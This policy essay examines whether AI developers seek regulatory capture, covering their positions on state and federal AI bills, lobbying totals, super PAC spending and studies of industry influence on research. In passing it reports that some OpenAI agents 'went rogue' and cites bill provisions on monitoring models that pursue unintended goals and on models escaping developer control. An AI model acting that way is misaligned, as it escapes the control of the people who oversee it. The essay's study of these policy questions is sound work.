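In the New York Times, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed that Congress instead require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce their risks. Anthropic already did this, so the requirement would have changed little for it. The moratorium would have required nothing of Anthropic and spared it any future state law, so a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have supported the moratorium or kept quiet.

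On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed that year, and Trump instead issued his December order against state AI laws. Large companies had lobbied hard for preemption, but their promises and money did not get it through Congress.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter bill that mainly required disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The bill exempted smaller companies from most of its requirements, so Anthropic's support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden them.

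In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat AI developers as complying with state rules if they had joined the European code of practice or signed a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had done both or was about to. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, describes California's SB 53 as a law that OpenAI originally opposed and later pushed to toughen.

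New York's RAISE Act complicates the picture of a cautious Anthropic and a reluctant OpenAI. After the legislature passed the first version in June 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that it was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that they had written it to leave small companies alone. Clark may have been speaking for Anthropic's interests, but a company trying to get rid of small competitors wouldn't normally object that a bill could hurt them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to SB 53, and both companies supported the version she signed in December.

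They therefore supported laws that required plans and reports, mostly ones they already produced. This fits the view that companies accept rules that are easy to follow. However, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it was certain to pass, while OpenAI's support came mostly afterwards.

### OpenAI asks for binding rules

In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also asked for a comprehensive federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks.

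On September 9 the company went much further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation before it adjourned. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the law to include:

- common tests and independent assessments of frontier models
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
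- compulsory monitoring for models that pursue a goal in ways people didn't intend
- prompt written notice to any organization whose protected systems a model breaks into
- shared ways to measure how close AI is to improving itself without human help

These duties would apply only to the "handful" of rich laboratories building the most capable systems. Lehane said the law shouldn't entrench incumbents or become a way to restrict open-weight models. If Congress followed this advice, the law would do little to exclude start-ups, but it might still delay a challenger that had nearly caught up.

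The company also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. It risked little by doing so, because the legislature had already passed all four, and Stanciuc reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before.

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treats the request as a reversal. Lehane partly conceded this, writing that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the California bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI could do. Shah's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that the request also came after some of OpenAI's agents went rogue.

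Those incidents happened in the summer, so they can't explain why OpenAI was already supporting state safety laws and a federal framework in early June. By then, California and New York had passed their laws. A national law that replaced them would have cost OpenAI less than one that added to them, so the company had a good commercial reason to want preemption. However, the September statement does not mention preemption and encourages states to keep legislating until Congress acts.

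A change in political power also explains part of the record. It fits OpenAI's retreat in early 2025, but the company had opposed SB 1047 months before Trump won the election. It doesn't fit September 2026, because Trump was still president.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press argued that the paper's proposals included concepts OpenAI had "helped kill in California". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode hoped that the company would stop attacking politicians who were pushing the policies it now endorsed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

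On September 15, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never supported a federal requirement for such audits. The bill would also preempt state laws, and seeing whether OpenAI still supported it without that provision would help to show what the company wants most.

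### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, set out its main terms:

- Developers would need independent evaluators to check their models and practices for catastrophic risk. They could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
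- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it about any imminent risk within 72 hours. They wouldn't need a licence and could certify themselves.
- The Commerce Department could stop a model only by going to a federal court and showing a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
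- The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.
- No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would have left laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same rules, but Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

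Safety advocates had other objections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Calvin pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from letting people use it. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as AI improved. But Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research.

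### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional staff had wanted to see the company's policy framework written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants to become law. He promised to revise the section on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. But he said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a bill that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

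He defended the need to go to court, arguing that the power to stop a model is substantial and that a government could abuse it. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about it, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

Cimino added that the damage thresholds came from California law. They did, but California uses them to decide which risks a developer must plan for and report. A threshold that makes sense for planning may be too high for deciding when the government can step in.

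In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: his team had made the text look like a complete bill, and the section on state laws was too broad. He said the team went beyond its task and he hadn't read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Amodei said he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047, if this had been a serious attempt to pass a law.

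His explanation could account for careless wording on preemption, but not for the court procedure, because Cimino had defended its purpose after the leak. Members of Congress can copy a draft into law even if the chief executive has not read it.

Hashim and Mowshowitz think that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. The company had good reason, since Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its technology. A developer that fears an arbitrary president would want a judge to make the decision, even if it believed its models could be dangerous. This motive explains the draft much better than a wish to exclude competitors. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would ask for strict, expensive audits, while audits by evaluators who certify themselves would probably be cheap, which helps small companies.

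The draft was also weaker than the bill OpenAI had partly endorsed a month earlier, so by the autumn of 2026 the two companies seemed to have swapped positions on SB 1047. But this compares OpenAI's public statement with Anthropic's private draft. OpenAI's private 2022 paper was also milder than what Altman later publicly told the Senate. Journalists are more likely to publish documents that contradict a company's image than ones that match it, so these two cases don't show that private requests are usually weaker than public ones.

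### Which requests fit the accusation?

| Company | Bill or proposal | Stated view of the risk | Position taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licences, 2023 | Future AI could do grave harm | Proposed them | Congress created no agency |
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022 | GPT-3 is not high-risk by itself | Opposed the high-risk label for general-purpose AI | No automatic label, but separate duties |
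| OpenAI | SB 1047, 2024 | Frontier AI is a national security matter | Opposed it | Newsom vetoed it |
| Google | SB 1047 | The head of its AI unit signed the extinction statement | Opposed it | Newsom vetoed it |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Zuckerberg dismissed fears of an AI takeover | Opposed it | Newsom vetoed it |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Catastrophe is possible and may be near | Sought weaker enforcement, then cautiously favoured it | Legislators amended it; Newsom vetoed it |
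| xAI | SB 1047 | Musk called AI an existential threat | Musk supported it | Newsom vetoed it |
| OpenAI and Google | Preemption, 2025 | Serious risks, but state laws could hold America back | Asked for it | Congress rejected it twice |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Very powerful AI may arrive within two years | Opposed it | The Senate removed it |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Same | Endorsed it | Became law |
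| OpenAI | SB 53 | Frontier AI needs consistent safety rules | Sought other ways to comply; supported it later | Became law |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier AI needs transparency | Supported the final version | Became law |
| OpenAI | National rules and parts of the FRONTIER Act, 2026 | AI calls for "extreme caution" | Asked for binding rules | Congress has not passed them |
| Anthropic | Its own federal draft, 2026 | AI could cause a catastrophe | Compulsory evaluations, a narrow power to block models, limits on states | Anthropic promised changes |

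Altman's licensing proposal is the only request here that comes close to warning about AI and then seeking rules that exclude rivals. Challengers would have needed an agency's approval to enter the market, and Altman saw some benefit in having few companies at the frontier. But he wanted to spare small developers, and he never turned the idea into a bill. OpenAI opposed a milder bill in California.

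The description "warn, then resist binding rules" fits more of the record. It fits OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 requests to the White House, as well as Google's position on both. It fits OpenAI's paper on the AI Act less well, because the paper described GPT-3 as fairly safe. It partly fits Anthropic's draft, which would have made evaluations compulsory but also made it difficult for anyone to stop a model. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 were similarly mixed.

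Several positions fit neither description. Anthropic opposed the ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53, though silence would have been easier. Musk supported a bill that would have bound his own company. In 2026, OpenAI asked for binding rules that would not apply to small competitors, which also counts against the idea that companies describe AI's dangers as a technical problem in order to keep standards voluntary. Meta resisted regulation without warning of catastrophe. In September 2026, Zuckerberg also pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

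SB 53 comes close to being a counterexample to the argument, because it puts its main duties on the largest developers and one of them asked for it. But it is weak evidence because it requires so little. A stronger test would be whether a developer supports a rule that could keep its own next model off the market. Altman proposed such a rule in 2023 and called a similar one disastrous in 2025. Anthropic's 2026 draft included a power to keep models off the market, but attached so many conditions that safety advocates doubted the government could ever use it.

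## What do spending records and studies of influence show?

American law requires AI companies to disclose much of the money they spend to influence lawmakers. In October 2026, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed the lobbying reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to its analysis, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the three companies spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

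The totals depend on how people count. POGO's growth rate implies that the companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the amounts in news reports for that quarter add up to only about $4.4 million. POGO may have included payments to outside lobbying firms that the other total leaves out, but spending is rising quickly by either count.

The companies can also easily afford to lobby. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about 2,200 times as much as the three companies together had spent on lobbying since the start of 2024.

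### Lobbying

The companies that warn of catastrophe are not the biggest lobbyists. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million and Google's parent company, Alphabet, $13.10 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put Meta's spending in the second quarter of 2026 at $5.99 million and OpenAI's at $1.2 million, a record for OpenAI. Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

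Meta has the largest lobbying budget, and it doesn't rely on warnings of an AI takeover. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has dismissed such fears. But Meta also lobbies on privacy, energy and children's safety online, and companies don't have to disclose how much they spend on each subject.

The industry has access to officials. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The consumer group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026).

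Bloomberg Government put payments to lobbyists for work on AI at almost $130 million in 2025. Some of these lobbyists work for groups that AI threatens. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, and an association of composers and music publishers spent more on lobbyists than Anthropic did.

Companies also lobby more when they are in trouble, which makes it hard to infer influence from spending. POGO linked the third-quarter increase to criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them intended to reduce harm, and the Federal Trade Commission had recently issued civil subpoenas. If threats from lawmakers cause lobbying, the years with the most lobbying may also produce the strictest laws, even when the lobbying works.

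Policy sometimes moves the way a big spender wants. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before, and the White House lifted its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents this as a reward for the industry's biggest spenders. But Anthropic had asked the government to restrict chip exports more tightly, so the decision favored one AI company over another. The timing also doesn't show that Nvidia's lobbying caused the decision.

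### Two networks of election money

AI companies, their executives and their investors have put far more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. These groups include super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) cites a tracker of spending, rather than donations, that puts the AI super PACs' total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

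The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, describes these donors as a small group trying to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. But the donors preferred different policies, and most of the money went to two networks that opposed each other:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million.
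- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to one of its groups, Public First Action, in two donations, as Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported for the New York Post.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the first camp's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future doesn't simply represent OpenAI, though news stories often link the two. OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules in September 2026, and Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

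At least one OpenAI researcher gave money to Leading the Future's opponents. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation, which may partly overlap with Public First's spending. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, started giving to the opposing side after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that candidates would stop talking about AI if a rich group might attack them.

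The side against state rules started with more money, but the other side has money too, including $40 million from Anthropic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Some lawmakers suspect that Anthropic's donations are a way to hold back its competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post that regulation benefits a company by hindering its rivals. Donation records can't rule this out, but they don't support it very well, because the candidate who received the most help from groups connected with Anthropic had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which exempts small developers from its main duties.

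### The fight over Alex Bores

That candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Earle put spending by the groups connected with Anthropic lower, at $10 million. The Intercept counted $21.3 million for both sides combined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That was 42% of everything the two networks spent in the primaries.

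Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation, and the RAISE Act was already law.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other state legislators than about who won the seat. If the spending did frighten them, fewer should sponsor AI bills in 2027, especially those who hope to run for Congress. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI.

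### The November results

Of the competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to the tally Stan cites from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). This is weak evidence that the money backfired, because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway.

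Super PACs can also make their record look better by supporting candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake claimed to have picked the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

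*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and crypto groups together lost nine of the first 12 competitive November races to have a result. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the two industries' money came from crypto, so these figures don't show how AI companies did on their own.

According to Stan, Leading the Future spent roughly $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats. Money spent on a safe seat hardly affects who wins, but the winner may be grateful for it. White thinks crypto groups use such donations to reward loyalty, and that much of their power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If AI groups work the same way, votes in Congress are a better measure of their influence than election results.

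The new Congress hasn't met yet, so there are no votes from which to judge whether the money worked. Even after members vote, its effect will be hard to judge because super PACs tend to choose candidates who already agree with them. A member who takes Leading the Future's help and votes to override state laws may have intended to do so all along. The best evidence would come from members who changed their position after a super PAC spent money in their race, or after they saw one attack a colleague.

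Records of election spending also have gaps. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry spent heavily to influence the new administration after Trump's election in November 2024, and that it received clear "returns". Trump did adopt policies the industry liked, but in July 2024, before most of that spending, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI.

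### Influence without receipts

The 17 experts in Wei and colleagues' study described channels through which companies can influence officials, most of which fall outside lobbying disclosure rules. The channels included agenda-setting, control over information, media coverage, and officials' respect for people who work at famous technology companies.

The experts' worry about weak or missing rules fits Leading the Future's aims better than a plot to impose expensive licences. However, the interviews took place before Leading the Future existed and before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. People who study AI policy also read much of the same research and news, so the 17 similar answers are not independent evidence.

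### Capture in 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to count such tactics in published news stories. They worked in these steps:

1. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research on capture, the team made a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories. They include lobbying, private meetings, officials who take jobs in industry, and hyping technologies.
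2. The team drew 25 articles at random from 100 that its experts had collected.
3. It searched for news from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. From 24,629 results it selected 75 Reuters articles.
4. Two researchers read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list.

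The final list contains 249 instances of capture mechanisms. All 25 of the experts' articles had at least one, as did 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

The number is less informative than it looks because the study's idea of capture is much broader than Carpenter and Moss's. For example, ignoring existing law is one of the most common mechanisms on the list. A company that violates copyright or privacy law may be doing something seriously wrong, but it hasn't necessarily shaped the law to serve its interests, and it may end up paying a fine.

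The researchers also often disagreed before they discussed their answers. They had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common in 35. Another team using the same list and articles might well reach a different total, although discussion can fix simple mistakes, such as a passage that one reader missed.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose its articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected but only 3% of the Reuters ones. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The experts had looked for stories about capture and, unsurprisingly, found more of them. Reuters' short news reports may also leave out lobbying that took place.

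Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes. But they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which requires a judgment about its extent. The study is more useful as a list of tactics and the reasons companies and officials give for them.

The researchers found such reasons in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest came next.

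### Evidence in public comments

When US agencies invite comments on draft rules, companies could overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in comments on AI.

The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and unusable files, they had 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group. The researchers used an AI model to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had marked up themselves.

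Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organizations. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses themselves did, so some companies may leave the legal arguments to them.

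More than half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, so companies weren't unusual in doing so. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society groups.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give business an information advantage. That conclusion is fair for cited evidence, but a company's main advantage over outsiders is knowledge it hasn't published. If OpenAI tells an agency in a comment how often a model failed an internal test, the comment contains valuable information but no citation. Tran and colleagues would count it as having little evidence, while an official who can't get the figure elsewhere might rely on it heavily.

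The study also can't show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the 40 proposals and requests haven't led to regulation. Research on other subjects has had mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often mention comments mainly to defend their rules in court.

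### Testimony in the Senate

Companies may have a larger advantage in hearings, where a committee decides whom to invite. Tran and colleagues write that industry is far ahead of other groups in influencing AI policy through congressional testimony, citing Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Leach analysed the themes of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, a series that included the hearing at which Altman proposed licences.

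A thematic analysis sorts what people said by subject. It can reveal assumptions that senators and witnesses share, so it is a good way to look for cultural capture, where officials come to see the world as the industry does. But senators may share an assumption with a witness because they already held it, or because it is true. Agreement also does not guarantee a law, since Congress never created the agency that both Altman and his critic Gary Marcus wanted.

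### Access, intent and changed outcomes

Carpenter and Moss's test requires intent and a changed outcome, not just access to officials. The spending records and the four studies provide much better evidence of companies' access to officials than of what changed as a result.

| Evidence | Access to officials | Intent | Changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying reports | Strong | Weak: they list subjects, but companies needn't state their position | None |
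| Election spending | Weak: super PACs must act independently of candidates | Strong where a group states its aims | Possibly the Bores primary, but no law |
| Wei and colleagues | Experts' accounts | Experts' opinions | None measured |
| Birhane and colleagues | Some reported meetings, lobbying and job changes | Some, from public statements | None measured |
| Tran and colleagues | Strong: businesses wrote the most comments | Weak: the study doesn't record what commenters asked for | None measured |
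| Leach | Strong for the witnesses | Some, from what witnesses asked for | None: Congress created no agency |

Documents about single bills come closer to passing the test. For example, both the intent behind Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and the change in the bill's text are on record.

A larger study could do the same for every change to the California, New York and Illinois laws. Researchers would list each provision a company asked to change, the reason it gave, who else wanted the change, and whether legislators made it. They would need to include failed requests, since counting only successes would exaggerate the companies' influence.

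### Did promises or warnings appear more often?

In the articles that Birhane and colleagues coded, the most common justifications were arguments against regulation. Two of them depend on a promise about AI. The objection that regulation slows innovation matters only if the innovation is worth having, and the appeal to national interest usually assumes that AI will bring wealth or power. A complaint about red tape doesn't require any claim about AI.

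Warnings of catastrophe weren't among the three most common justifications. They had a reasonable chance of appearing there, because the researchers wrote down each justification in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and because one of the three periods included Britain's AI summit in November 2023, where governments discussed catastrophic risk.

The list of mechanisms was less neutral. It draws on research about tobacco, oil and drug companies, which have often denied that their products were dangerous, so it has an entry for playing down risks but none for exaggerating them. A researcher who thought a company was spreading fear to win influence would have had to record it as hype or as "ethics washing", which means claiming to protect safety while doing little about it. The articles also end in March 2025, long before OpenAI asked for binding rules and Anthropic mentioned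 human extinction in its prospectus.

Election spending supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Leading the Future, which promises benefits from AI if governments regulate it lightly, started with about $100 million, while Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million. Yet Public First outspent Leading the Future in the Bores race, the most expensive contest between them.

How often people use an argument is also a poor measure of how well it works. Lawmakers hear from every industry that regulation stifles innovation, and they are used to ignoring it. Very few companies warn that their own product could kill everyone, so that warning might have more effect each time a lawmaker hears it.

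## Do companies and donors decide who counts as an AI expert?

Lobbyists and campaign money reach officials directly. Companies and wealthy donors can also influence officials indirectly, through the researchers whom officials ask for advice. An industry has captured a field's talent and funding if the field depends on it for jobs, grants, data and computing power. Critics think this is happening with AI in four steps:

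1. Promises and warnings about AI attract investors, donors and recruits.
2. The companies and foundations with the money decide which questions get staff and computing power.
3. Researchers who work on those questions publish more and become the best-known experts.
4. Governments that need advice turn to them.

Some evidence supports the first step. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million for work on AI safety. In 2021 Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and he later said his goal was also to make AI safer, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. So concern about AI's dangers had brought money to both companies well before the extinction statement of 2023.

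### Where the researchers and computers are

Most new AI specialists join companies, though the share has fallen. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. The number going into industry barely changed, at 288 compared with 280, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Quartz noted that Google and OpenAI support the index and that people at AI companies helped write it, but these figures come from a separate survey of university departments. They count only first jobs, so they miss professors who later leave for a company.

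Companies have a much bigger lead in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Its public data covered only 10–20% of the total, so the exact shares are uncertain. The largest system it found, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips. According to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more.

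A professor without a supercomputer can still become a respected expert on AI. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four chips, and that institutions with little computing power still produced some highly cited work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) makes a similar argument about papers on language technology.

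But that professor can't train a frontier model and has to rely on developers for information about how they trained theirs. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI considered notable, and universities produced one without a company's help. Stanford HAI reports that developers kept the training code for 80 of the 95 private.

Governments have paid for some alternatives. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to shared computers, supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Private budgets are much larger. In 2021, Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory as the $1.5 billion the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI, according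 to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Company money in universities

The usual comparison is with tobacco. In 1954, American cigarette makers took out a full-page newspaper advertisement promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They set up a research council, which had spent more than $130 million on work by independent scientists by 1986. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the council operated. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The council funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. Much of the science was good, but most of it was unrelated to the effects of smoking.

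Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found enough information about funding for 149 of them, and 77 of those (52%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 (58%) had received such money, and 32 had some financial connection to these companies if student fellowships and past jobs are included.

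These numbers are good evidence that company money was common at four elite universities, but they don't show that companies singled out their critics. Of the 83 professors who worked on AI in general, 48 (also 58%) had taken company money. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. They note that researchers know the tobacco industry's motives only because lawsuits forced it to release its documents. They also point out that Google itself has used their argument, questioning a watchdog's criticism because the software company Oracle had funded the watchdog.

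A larger and more recent count gives a lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged money from a company and 51% acknowledged a public or nonprofit funder. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas counted funding for each paper rather than over a researcher's whole career, and they probably missed many papers by company employees, who have no grant to acknowledge.

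However, company-funded papers were more influential. About 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. This could be because companies pick good researchers, give them better equipment or publicize their work.

### Influence over questions and over answers

Companies can influence a field without anyone in it being dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers who already share its outlook and then doesn't interfere with their work. For example, drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding helped those researchers become prominent, and their methods spread.

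The best measurement of this kind of influence comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles showed any sign of such a connection.

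Articles with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred to blame their users, but the researchers say they can't prove that funding caused it. Scientists may also work with companies on misinformation because only the companies have the data.

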